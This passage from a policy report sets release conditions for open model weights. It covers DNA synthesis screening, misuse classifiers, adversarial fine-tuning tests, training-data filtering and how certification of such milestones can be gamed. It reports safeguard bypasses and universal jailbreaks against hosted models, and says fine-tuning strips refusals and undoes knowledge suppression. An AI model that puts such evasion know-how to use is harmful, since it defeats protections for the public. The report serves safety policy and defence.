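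Nobody knows how many dangerous buyers would choose their supplier this way. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a buyer may not know which suppliers screen well. Monrad and colleagues want policies to preserve that uncertainty. For a release rule, this means publishing overall coverage but not the names of suppliers that failed a test. The government's public list of approved suppliers reveals more than that, though honest buyers need it to follow the rules.

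Staff also have to refuse the dangerous orders that the software flags. If they mistakenly approve one in ten of them, the figure in the first row falls from 78% to 70%.

### A model clause

This clause is for a developer whose closed model has turned out to give substantial help with designing dangerous biological material. As with the patching clause, no study shows that meeting its thresholds would make a release safe.

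> The developer will publish the model's weights when the certifier named in this policy confirms in writing that all these conditions hold:
>
> 1. The makers of the screening tools that suppliers use have had supervised access to the model for at least 90 days, and have updated their tools in response to what they found.
> 2. Each tool counted toward condition 3 flags at least 97% of the dangerous sequences in a confidential test and at most 1% of the harmless ones. An outside body prepared the test using the model with its refusals removed.
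> 3. Suppliers that use a tool meeting condition 2 handle at least 95% of the world's orders for synthetic DNA. If the certifier cannot establish whether a supplier screens, its orders count as unscreened.
> 4. The suppliers counted in condition 3 verify the identity of every customer. In unannounced tests that use harmless material and enough orders to support the result, they stop at least 90% of flagged orders from customers without a legitimate use.
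> 5. Every new benchtop DNA synthesizer on sale requires authorization from a verified screening service for each job. Owners have updated, replaced or retired at least 80% of the older machines that lack this control.
> 6. A law or government policy counts only once it is in force, and only for the orders and machines it covers. Pledges, memberships and suppliers' own statements do not count.
> 7. The tests in conditions 2 and 4 are no more than six months old on the day of release. The developer has paid in advance for outside experts to repeat them every year for five years, and to help toolmakers fix any weakness they find.
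> 8. The certifier has published the overall results. It shares the test sequences and the names of failing suppliers only with vetted people who need them to make repairs.

Condition 3 will be the hardest to meet. The certifier would need confidential sales figures from many suppliers, including those in countries without a screening rule. The American policy will not be in full force until October 2027, and Sentinel Bio's less demanding coverage target is for 2030, so a developer that adopts this clause should expect to wait years. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but leave more suppliers that could fill a dangerous order.

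If the developer meets every threshold exactly and dangerous orders are spread like ordinary ones, suppliers would stop 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 83%, of the dangerous orders. Roughly one in six would still get through. This may be acceptable if a buyer would still need rare skills to use the material. It is much less reassuring if the model also supplies those skills, because one successful attack could start a pandemic.

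### What screening leaves unprotected

Gronvall told *Science* that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Screening synthesis orders does not block these methods. Screening also does little against a state that makes its own DNA, and nothing against hacking or chemical weapons. Sentinel Bio is starting a program on other points of control, including contract research companies, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then shift their effort elsewhere.

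Gronvall supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. These defenses can limit the damage no matter how an attacker obtained the pathogen. If a model mainly helps people grow or spread a pathogen they already have, even perfect screening of DNA orders would not reduce that risk. A developer should therefore find out which steps its model makes easier before it chooses a milestone.

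## Writing a milestone for classifiers and built-in safeguards

Misuse classifiers are one of the main safeguards on hosted models. Unlike DNA screening, they usually run on the model developer's own servers, so someone who downloads the weights can avoid them.

### What a classifier guards

A misuse classifier is a separate AI system that reads a user's request, the model's answer, or both, and estimates whether they are harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build one. The developer labels thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. When a request scores above a threshold, the host can block the answer or pass the request to a weaker model. A lower threshold catches more misuse but turns away more honest users.

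A classifier protects a model only where someone runs the two together. Suppose a developer promises to publish its weights once its classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests. Even if the developer meets that condition honestly, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier.

Even on a hosted service, the 99% is only part of the protection. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 400 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

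1 − 0.99^400

or about 98%. If the host banned the attacker after five blocked attempts, the probability would fall to about 5%. Real attempts are not independent, and a banned attacker can open another account. But the classifier clearly works much better when the host also watches its users, which a developer cannot do for downloaded copies.

A host can also repair its safeguards. According to The Next Web, when the nonprofit Far.ai tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks. These techniques unlock a wide range of harmful behavior, and both companies could patch their hosted models against them.

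A safeguard milestone is therefore useful only if it concerns classifiers that other companies will keep running after the release, or built-in safeguards that survive modification of the model.

### Classifiers that other companies run

Few people own the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so many users of the largest open models will rent access from a hosting company or cloud provider. The host can put a classifier in front of the model. The classifier works even if a customer has fine-tuned away the model's refusals, because it is a separate system that the customer does not control.

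Customers can still switch to a host without classifiers. Suppose hosts with good classifiers handle 90% of a model's rented use, and their classifiers stop 95% of dangerous requests. They would block about 86% of the misuse that goes through hosts. If half of all misuse happened on attackers' own machines, the overall figure would be about 43%, and it would fall further as attackers found the hosts without classifiers. A milestone based on host classifiers mainly hinders low-skill attackers, who are also the attackers that closed deployment delays most.

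Email and malware filters examine the message or program that reaches the victim, so they work the same wherever the attacker ran the model. But an email filter does not detect an attacker who breaks in through a flaw in a server. Neither kind of defense helps when someone with a private copy of the model asks it how to grow a pathogen, so that risk needs a different milestone or a model that cannot explain how.

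### What a closed deployment can contribute

During a closed deployment, the developer can collect records of real misuse, which others need as examples to build their own classifiers. Anthropic, for instance, keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It then deletes nearly all of the data, so a developer with a similar policy would have to extract examples and remove customers' details within 30 days, before sharing the examples with hosts.

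These records will be incomplete because people behave differently on a service that can ban them, and a patient attacker may wait until the weights can be downloaded. Hosted fine-tuning can fill some of the gaps, and the developer's own testers can fill others by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. A maker of email filters, for example, needs to see the phishing messages the model can write, including ones no customer has requested.

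Defenders can also use fine-tuning access to build tools. Thinking Machines gives two examples. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws, and OpenAI turned its open gpt-oss models into classifiers. Before the weights are released, however, a classifier built from the closed model has to stay on the developer's servers, so a hosting company cannot run it independently. Defenders could instead use the closed model to label examples, then train a smaller open classifier on them, if the developer's terms allow it.

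### Open classifiers and their adoption

Hosts can start with an existing classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in two sizes in October 2025. The host gives it a written policy and a piece of content, and it reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. A host can respond to a new kind of misuse by editing the policy instead of training a new classifier. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to check all the content on a large platform.

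The extra computing could deter hosts. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, and in some launches its safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing. At that level, a host would need about 19% more computing than a competitor that checked nothing (1/0.84 = 1.19).

*Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a cheaper classifier that Mistral released in August 2026. It has three billion parameters and runs on one graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. The classifier takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and returns a score after a single pass through the model. The host chooses the score threshold.

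Mistral measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On ToxicChat, a test built from real questions to a chatbot, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports an F1 score of 84.1% for Shieldstral and 79.8% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. If Shieldstral's precision and recall were equal, it would miss about one harmful request in six. Mistral also warns that Shieldstral is less reliable on disguised text and very long documents, and attackers can use both. None of the listed tests is dedicated to advanced hacking or pathogen design, so good scores on them would be weak evidence for a release decision.

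There is little public evidence about adoption. OpenAI names Discord, SafetyKit, Tomoro and the safety group ROOST as early testers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page on Hugging Face showed 5,595 downloads in a month for the larger version of the classifier. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b had more than three million in an earlier month. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a single copy could screen millions of requests, but the difference suggests that most people who download the model do not download its matching classifier.

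Microsoft Foundry's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists the smaller version for Microsoft's cloud customers, and the hosting company Baseten offers Shieldstral. Mistral does not host Shieldstral, according to its *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so customers have to set it up or find a company that will. These listings show that hosts could use the classifiers, but not that any host runs them on dangerous requests. A milestone should therefore measure the share of traffic that hosts check.

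### Anthropic's condition for Mythos-class models

So far, the best-known safeguard condition has applied to a hosted release. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners in April 2026, it said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). It planned to test them on a less dangerous Opus model before using them on models as capable as Mythos. Willison thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off because it gave trusted teams time to get ahead of the risk.

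Anthropic set no date or pass mark. On May 28 it reported "swift progress", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On June 9, 63 days after Project Glasswing began, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were now robust enough.

Anthropic said that its classifiers that day flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also reported that the hacking classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of attack tasks, although nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test. In a program that paid outsiders to find bypasses, more than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute had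 made progress toward one in a short initial test.

The condition soon faced a real challenge. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. The US government then imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access on June 12. Anthropic judged the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also caused more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

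This outcome is workable for a hosted model because Anthropic could switch the model off and close the gap that an outsider had found in its safeguards. A developer that met the same condition and then published its weights could do neither, and attackers would not need a jailbreak.

The closer comparison for an open-weight release is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched the same day. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners. Anthropic still limits Mythos 5's successor to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. So Anthropic has accepted public access to the model with classifiers in place, but not to the version with fewer safeguards. Publishing the weights would make an even less restricted version available to everyone.

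### Testing a model without its refusals

A condition on the model itself should assume that someone will remove its refusals. Some open models already refuse very little. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

In an adversarial fine-tuning test, the developer does what an attacker might do after release: it trains a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests or to become better at dangerous tasks, then measures what the copy can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

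Thinking Machines has since reported such a test for Inkling, as part of the evidence that publishing the model was unlikely to add material risk. The test also covered Inkling-Small, and used hacking tasks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Outside testers included FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in the same areas, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also ran its own tests in 17 languages, pairing harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes.

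When Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights in July, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights of the smaller model, Inkling-Small, would follow once testing was done. The company's account of the tests includes no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close either model came to adding a new risk.

Passing this kind of test means the model is not dangerous enough to need its refusals. It does not show that the refusals last, and Thinking Machines says they are not a durable safeguard. The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. Casper and colleagues note that the choice of training data strongly affects the outcome, and that a safeguard can withstand one method and fail against another. A developer could therefore pass by running a single weak test. A release rule should fix the testers' budget in advance, give them the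 tools that real users would have, and let them choose their own methods.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some safeguards aim to make the model less capable of harm, so that removing its refusals achieves less. Developers can try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training, but Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone even leading methods within dozens of steps. Outside teams have found that these defenses withstand several hundred steps at best, while their developers often report much higher figures. This is a good reason not to let developers certify their own defenses.

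Filtering the training data has worked better, at least in biology. The developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training. In research by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defenses added after training, without a significant loss of performance. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

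The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. This matters because many models can now search the web. Models with expert knowledge may search better than models without it, as may be true of people, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. They also cite a study that found one attempt at filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They interpret the evidence to mean that filtering a whole field of science can be durable, while filtering a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity is not.

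Thinking Machines suggests that biology may suit this approach because much biological knowledge comes from particular experiments, so a model has to read about it and cannot easily work it out. Hacking relies more on general programming skill, and much of the knowledge needed to attack a system is also needed to defend it.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. In AISI's later tests, K3.1 Pro still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. These results are for the model as Moonshot released it, so they don't show how much of the lost ability further training would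 restore.

| Safeguard | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Durability after release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own classifier | Works only where someone runs it | None on other people's machines |
| Trained refusals | Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply instead | Very low |
| Suppressing knowledge after training | Withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning at best | Low |
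| Filtering biology from training data | Withstood thousands of steps in some studies; one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective | The best so far, but weaker when users supply the missing information |
| Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking score of 81% instead of 90.5% | Not measured by these scores |

Filtering is also hard to fit into a release rule because a developer has to do it before or during training. Casper and colleagues warn that a failure may become apparent only at the end of a long training run. If the test during the closed deployment shows that the filter failed, waiting longer will not fix the model. The developer would have to train again, rely on other defenses, or keep the weights closed.

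### A model clause

The clause below is for a developer worried about hacking and fraud. It allows a release without outside defenses only if the model stays below a danger limit after serious attempts to modify it. As in the earlier clauses, the thresholds are judgments. The testers' budget of $100,000 is roughly what Epoch AI spent preparing its Firefox attack. Real attackers may spend more, so the developer should raise the budget for a model that could interest a state. Condition 5 is included because hosted models refused to help Hugging Face during an attack.

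> The developer will publish the model's weights when the certifier named in this policy confirms in writing that condition 1 holds, and that either condition 2 or all of conditions 3 to 7 hold:
>
> 1. Two independent teams have tested the exact files that the developer will publish. Each team could modify the model in any way, had at least $100,000 to spend on computing, and could use web search and common hacking tools. The developer has published the scores before and after modification, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
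> 2. In every test, the modified model stayed below a limit that the developer published before testing began. The limit is a fixed score and does not rise when a rival releases a stronger model.
> 3. Companies that together handle at least 90% of the rented use of comparable open-weight models run a misuse classifier on all requests to this model and to modified versions of it. Offering customers an optional classifier does not count.
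> 4. In a confidential test of each company's live service, the classifier stops at least 95% of dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and at most 1% of harmless ones. The company suspends accounts that repeatedly trigger it.
> 5. Each company can give a verified defender access without the classifier within one day.
> 6. Testers have used the modified model to make new phishing messages and malicious programs. Email and malware filters that protect at least 80% of users in the markets the developer named in advance stop at least 95% of them. The filters' makers received examples from the closed deployment at least 90 days before this test.
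> 7. For each serious kind of attack that conditions 3 to 6 would not stop, such as a break-in by someone running the model privately, a separate milestone for patched software or another suitable defense has been met.
> 8. The developer's own classifiers, the model's refusals and statements about filtered training data do not count toward any condition.

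## Certifying a milestone, and how certification is gamed

The model clauses for patches, DNA screening and classifiers all end the wait when a named certifier confirms in writing that the conditions hold. A good certifier could see the evidence, would gain little from saying either yes or no, and could hold up the release by saying no. None of the obvious candidates meets all three requirements.

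### Who could certify

| Certifier | What it can observe | Gain from an early finding | Gain from a late finding | Authority over the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its model, tests and usage logs, but little of what defenders have installed | Wider adoption of its model | Hosting revenue and data about users | Full, because it holds the weights |
| A government institute, such as UK AISI or CAISI | The model, if the developer shares it, and possibly classified information about threats | Credit for helping the national AI industry | Less risk of blame for a disaster | Depends on new laws or the developer's promise |
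| An independent auditor | The records that its contract covers | A satisfied client that may hire it again | More paid work and a safer reputation | Only what the developer grants |
| The defenders | Their own repairs and installations | A good report on their own work | More time, and longer exclusive use of the model | None, though they can withhold evidence |

The developer knows the most about the model, but outsiders have little way to check the developer's judgment. Özcan and colleagues give two examples from 2025. OpenAI assessed its delayed open model under an internal framework that had no outside oversight. Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one.

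Hiring outside testers solves only part of this problem. The four outside groups that tested Inkling for Thinking Machines examined only the model, so even perfect results would not have shown that defenders were ready for it.

UK AISI and CAISI can test models too, as they did with Kimi K3. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing such institutes with security agencies so they can use classified information and share their conclusions without exposing weaknesses. But the institutes' priorities differ. In 2025, Britain's was strongly committed to frontier safety, Singapore's seemed to focus more on particular applications, and the future of the American one was uncertain. The American bills that would let the government block a model are still pending, so for now an institute would have authority over a release only if the developer publicly promised not to release the weights without its approval.

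An independent auditor can inspect confidential records under contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Anyone relying on an audit today therefore has to trust the developer to some extent.

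Brundage and colleagues also warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they call for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. An auditor that depends on its client for income has a reason to please it, so they want other ways of paying auditors. For a release rule, the developer could pay the whole fee in advance to a third party, which would pay the auditor regardless of its findings.

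Their proposal mainly covers audits of developers. An auditor certifying a defense milestone would also need evidence from hospitals, software maintainers or DNA companies that have no contract with the auditor. These defenders know best what they have installed, but they would be assessing their own work. Some may also benefit from a longer delay before release. For example, a security firm with early access to the model can sell a service that its competitors cannot match.

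Dividing the work is probably the best arrangement. Defenders would report what they have installed, and the auditor would check a random sample of the reports. A government institute would review any evidence too sensitive for the auditor. The auditor would then sign the finding, so one organization is clearly responsible for it. The developer could correct factual errors in the draft but could not change the conclusion.

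### What Gold Eagle has published

To certify a patching milestone, the certifier needs a flaw record that the developer does not control. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the US government launched on July 14, 2026, could provide one. It collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to the people who need them. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

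So far, Gold Eagle has provided little that a certifier could use. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and prioritize flaws and to coordinate the checking of scans, but gave no number of flaws or patches and, as Commey notes, no repair times. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), from August, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September alert from the law firm Wiley, contain no such figures either. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should set a baseline now "or nobody will ever know if this helped."

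Gold Eagle's data will also be incomplete because participation is voluntary. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people to report a new flaw first to the company or maintainer responsible for the software, not to Gold Eagle. Some companies also have reasons not to participate at all. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share such information, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* warned that the law would expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it.

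Even complete data would probably show when someone reported a flaw and when a patch came out, but not how many systems had installed it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. Gold Eagle could still help a certifier by independently dating each report. A developer could send its findings to Gold Eagle and to maintainers on the same day, and ask the clearinghouse to publish a monthly count of how many have a released fix. That would make it harder for the developer to drop unrepaired flaws from its list.

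### Reasons to certify late or early

Commey describes a developer's own interest as

π − χJ

where π is its profit under a release policy, J is the harm to society, and χ is the share of that harm that the developer bears. If χ is small, the developer's best choice can differ greatly from society's.

Suppose that publishing a month before defenses are ready would earn a developer $4 million and add $100 million to the expected harm. A developer that bears 2% of the harm expects to lose only $2 million from it, so it gains by publishing. It would wait only if it bore more than 4%. The same developer can also gain by waiting too long. Suppose another month of closed deployment would earn it $4 million in subscriptions but cost society $100 million in attacks that defenders could have prevented with access to the model. The developer would again bear only $2 million of the harm, so it would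 gain by staying closed.

A developer that earns money from hosted access may therefore never certify that its milestone has been met, because, as Commey points out, the income continues whether or not the delay protects anyone. A developer that hopes to make its model an industry standard may instead certify the milestone too soon.

A developer's incentive can also change during the wait. If a rival publishes a comparable model, customers may stop paying for the developer's hosted model, and the developer may then prefer to release its weights. Releasing early may be right, but the developer should give that reason openly, and the certifier should not record the milestone as met.

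### Four general ways to game a milestone

A developer can choose a milestone that is easy to meet. Suppose 88% of systems already have a protection when the developer promises to wait for 90%. Reaching the target would protect only one in six of the remaining systems. Starting from 40%, it would protect five in six. The certifier should therefore measure the starting level before the developer sets a threshold, and publish both numbers. It should also check that the milestone addresses the danger found in testing.

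People can also improve the measure without improving the defense. If a developer pays maintainers for every report they close, the maintainers may close the easy ones first and reject the difficult ones. CyberScoop's *Found fast, fixed slow*, a commentary written before Gold Eagle's launch, warned that the clearinghouse could find more problems than it solves unless the government designed it around patching. A milestone that counts discoveries would reward finding problems even if nobody fixed them.

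To guard against this, the certifier can use a second measure that nobody is paid to improve. For instance, it could hire a team to try to break into a random sample of protected systems, with their owners' permission. If the share of patched systems rises from 60% to 90% but the team breaks in as often as before, the patches are not protecting systems as expected. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of just validating the ones a company has chosen.

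A third method is to change the target during the wait. A developer stuck at 70% might lower the threshold, exclude a difficult industry, or redefine "protected". Some changes are reasonable, for example when testers discover a better barrier than the one in the original rule. The certifier should approve each change in advance and report the result under both the old and new definitions, so readers can see when a failure became a pass without any improvement in the defenses.

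Finally, the developer can certify defenses against an older model and release a newer one. Defenses that stopped GLM-5.2, for example, might have failed against GLM-5.3, which was much better at attacking browsers. A certificate should therefore include checksums of the files the developer will publish, and become invalid if those files change.

A certificate can go out of date even if the model's files stay the same, because new software can make the model better at carrying out long attacks, and defenders can switch off a protection that causes trouble. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true.

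### What 299 clean tests show

A milestone often requires a defense to fail in fewer than 1% of cases. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%. The chance that n random, independent tests all succeed is 0.99^n. To claim a lower failure rate at 95% confidence, a tester needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 tests without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the defense fails less than 1% of the time. This confidence level means that a defense that fails 1% of the time or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the defense is good enough. If one failure occurs, the tester needs 473 tests in total to make the same claim. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure.

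The developer can easily manipulate the result if it can repeat the tests. A defense with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests in a set. If ten auditors each run a new set, the chance that at least one of them reports no failures is about 40%. The developer could publish that report and leave out the other nine. To prevent this, the developer should register every set with the certifier before testing begins, and the certifier should publish the number of sets registered.

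The tests must also be independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 requests and makes about ten small variations of each. If the variations of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has little more than 30 independent cases. A result with no failures would then support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

To certify a coverage milestone, the certifier can estimate the share of protected systems from a random sample. Suppose 92% of the sampled systems have a fix. With a sample of 200, the certifier can be 95% confident only that coverage is above about 89%, so it could not confirm a 90% milestone. With a sample of 1,000, the lower limit rises to about 90.6%, which would be enough. If owners can decline to take part, however, well-run organizations are more likely to answer, and a larger sample will not correct that bias.

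These calculations are a poor guide to how a defense will perform against an attacker, because attackers do not choose cases at random. Suppose a defense fails only against one unusual disguise, which appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary cases. The chance that 299 random tests all miss it is 0.9999^299, or about 97%. An attacker who discovers the disguise can use it every time, so the defense's failure rate against that attacker is 100%.

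Software patching has the same problem. If 99% of a company's servers have a patch, an attacker can scan for the remaining 1%, and breaking into one server may be enough to reach the others. High coverage still reduces the number of easy targets, but 99% coverage doesn't mean that an attack has a 99% chance of failing.

The certifier should therefore use random tests to measure ordinary performance and hire skilled people to look for failures. The skilled search cannot produce a simple failure rate, so the certifier should report how many people searched, how long they had, what tools they used, and how much work it took to find each failure. Finding no failures does not prove that there are none. Amazon's researchers, for instance, got around Claude Fable 5's safeguards after long outside testing.

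### Defenders who hold up the release

A defense milestone gives other people the power to delay a release, even if they never asked for it. Some may delay it simply because they are overloaded. Otto (2026), in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*, reports that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed open-source maintainers, and that some no longer accept them. If a milestone required these maintainers to confirm a repair, they might never respond, and the developer could be left waiting.

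Adding an official body to the process can create another queue. Gold Eagle's reports go to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies disclose and fix flaws. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the center lacked the funding for enough analysts to handle a program of that size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review.

The problem grows quickly with the number of organizations. Suppose a milestone depends on 50 of them, each with a 95% chance of being ready within a year. If their delays are independent, the chance that all 50 will be ready by then is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the milestone requires only 45, the chance rises to about 96%, but up to five organizations may still be exposed when the model is released, and an attacker can look for them.

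Money can help when the delay comes from a lack of staff. Commey lists patch funding and deployment support as possible measures, and a developer could include both in its budget for the closed deployment. Money helps less when an organization benefits from the delay. Defenders should therefore supply evidence but not vote on the release, and where possible, the certifier should be able to check their protection without their help.

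Organizations that don't reply to the certifier are harder to handle. Counting them as ready may hide serious exposure, but counting them as unready means they can block the release by ignoring the certifier's letters. A reasonable compromise is to count them as unready, set the threshold low enough that some of them won't block the release, and require separate evidence for any organization whose failure could endanger many people.

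A developer that profits from hosted access could also cause delays by giving defenders slow service, few accounts or no technical help, then blame them for missing the milestone. The certifier should record when each defender asked for access or support and when the developer provided it. The developer should not be able to use a delay it caused to justify withholding the weights.

### Announcing that a milestone is unmet

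Publishing progress lets outsiders check whether the developer has a good reason to wait, but attackers can read the same report. If the certifier announces that banks have met a patching threshold and power companies have not, attackers learn which industry to study. A list of programs without a fix would be even more useful to them.

The certifier's own files are also a target for hackers. Moussouris raised this concern about the database behind Gold Eagle, because a hacker who broke in could find many companies' unpatched flaws in one place. A certifier can reduce the risk by collecting only the counts it needs and leaving the technical details with the defenders.

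The certifier should decide how much to put in the public report based on what attackers can already see. Attackers can scan public web servers, so they would learn little from an overall figure for those servers. They know much less about equipment inside private networks, so the certifier should be more careful with figures for hospitals or factories. A sensible public report would state which conditions hold, when they were last measured, and the overall coverage. The certifier could publish the details once defenders have repaired the weakness.

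Too much secrecy, however, would let a developer that does not want to release its model keep reporting that the milestone was unmet for reasons it could not disclose. A second reviewer with access to the full evidence should therefore state publicly whether it agrees. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose redacted reports for the public and complete ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

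### A checklist for the certifier

Commey argues that a period of early access for defenders should depend on concrete milestones: tested patches, protected assets, coverage of open-source components, and support for organizations that could not otherwise deploy a fix. Without records of these, nobody can tell whether early access gave defenders a real head start or was just privileged access that never led to protection.

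Commey also lists the minimum evidence for a release decision, divided among developers, hosting companies, organizations that adopt the model, the security community, and regulators. The first six rows below adapt that list. The remaining rows and the standards in the last column are additions that address the problems with certification.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | Standard before the certifier signs |
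|---|---|---|
| Substitutes available to each group of attackers, and the users whom public release would newly enable | Developer | The certifier has updated the list within the past 30 days |
| Results of harmful fine-tuning, and the worst plausible outcomes | Developer | Outside testers used the exact files planned for release |
| Concentrated abuse, banned users who return, gaps in logging, and refusals of legitimate emergency work | Hosting companies | The records cover the whole closed deployment |
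| Running costs, data restrictions and security staff | Organizations that may adopt the model | The sample includes small organizations and public services |
| Time from access to a tested patch, coverage of maintainers, speed of installation, and any benefit to attackers | Maintainers and security firms | The certifier checked installation on a sample that the developer did not choose |
| Substitutes worldwide, market concentration, incidents, and limits on enforcement across borders | Regulator or standards body | The evidence includes other countries |
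| Coverage at the start of the wait | Certifier | Someone measured it before the developer set the threshold |
| Every change to the milestone | Developer | The certifier approved each one and reported results under both definitions |
| Every test, including failures and unfinished ones | Testers | The developer registered each test before it began |
| Attempts to find failures deliberately | Independent attack team | The report states the team's time, tools and budget |
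| Payments, free access and other ties to the developer | Certifier and defenders | The certifier has published them |
| Organizations that are not ready, and why | Defenders | The certifier knows which delays the developer caused |
| Assumptions that would cancel the certificate | Certifier | All of them still hold on the day of release |

For the last row, Commey suggests reopening a decision after events such as evidence that people have removed a model's guardrails or a failure to deploy promised protections. If either happens while the model is closed, the certifier can suspend its approval and repeat the relevant tests. The certifier can't fix the problem this way after release, so it should recheck the conditions that change fastest, such as available substitutes and installed patches, in the final week before release.

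## Combining a date with a milestone

A certifier can approve a milestone too early, and a milestone can go unmet for years if defenders don't finish their work. A fixed date avoids both problems, but the developer then releases the weights that day whether or not anyone is protected. A developer can combine a date with a milestone so that each limits the damage when the other fails.

### Four mixed rules

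The simplest combination adds a deadline to a milestone. A developer might publish its weights when patched software runs on 90% of the relevant servers or after twelve months, whichever comes first. The deadline prevents slow defenders from delaying the release indefinitely. Project Zero's former 90+30 rule had a similar deadline, under which the team published the details of an unpatched flaw after 90 days.

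With a minimum wait, the developer publishes only when the milestone is met and a set time, say six months, has passed. If the certifier wrongly approves the milestone in the third week, the certifier has the rest of the six months to discover the mistake.

A developer can also start with a date and add a review. It might promise to release the weights in six months but allow a reviewer to postpone the release after checking the defenses shortly before that date. A reviewer can consider evidence that is hard to turn into a threshold, but a developer that controls the review can keep postponing the release.

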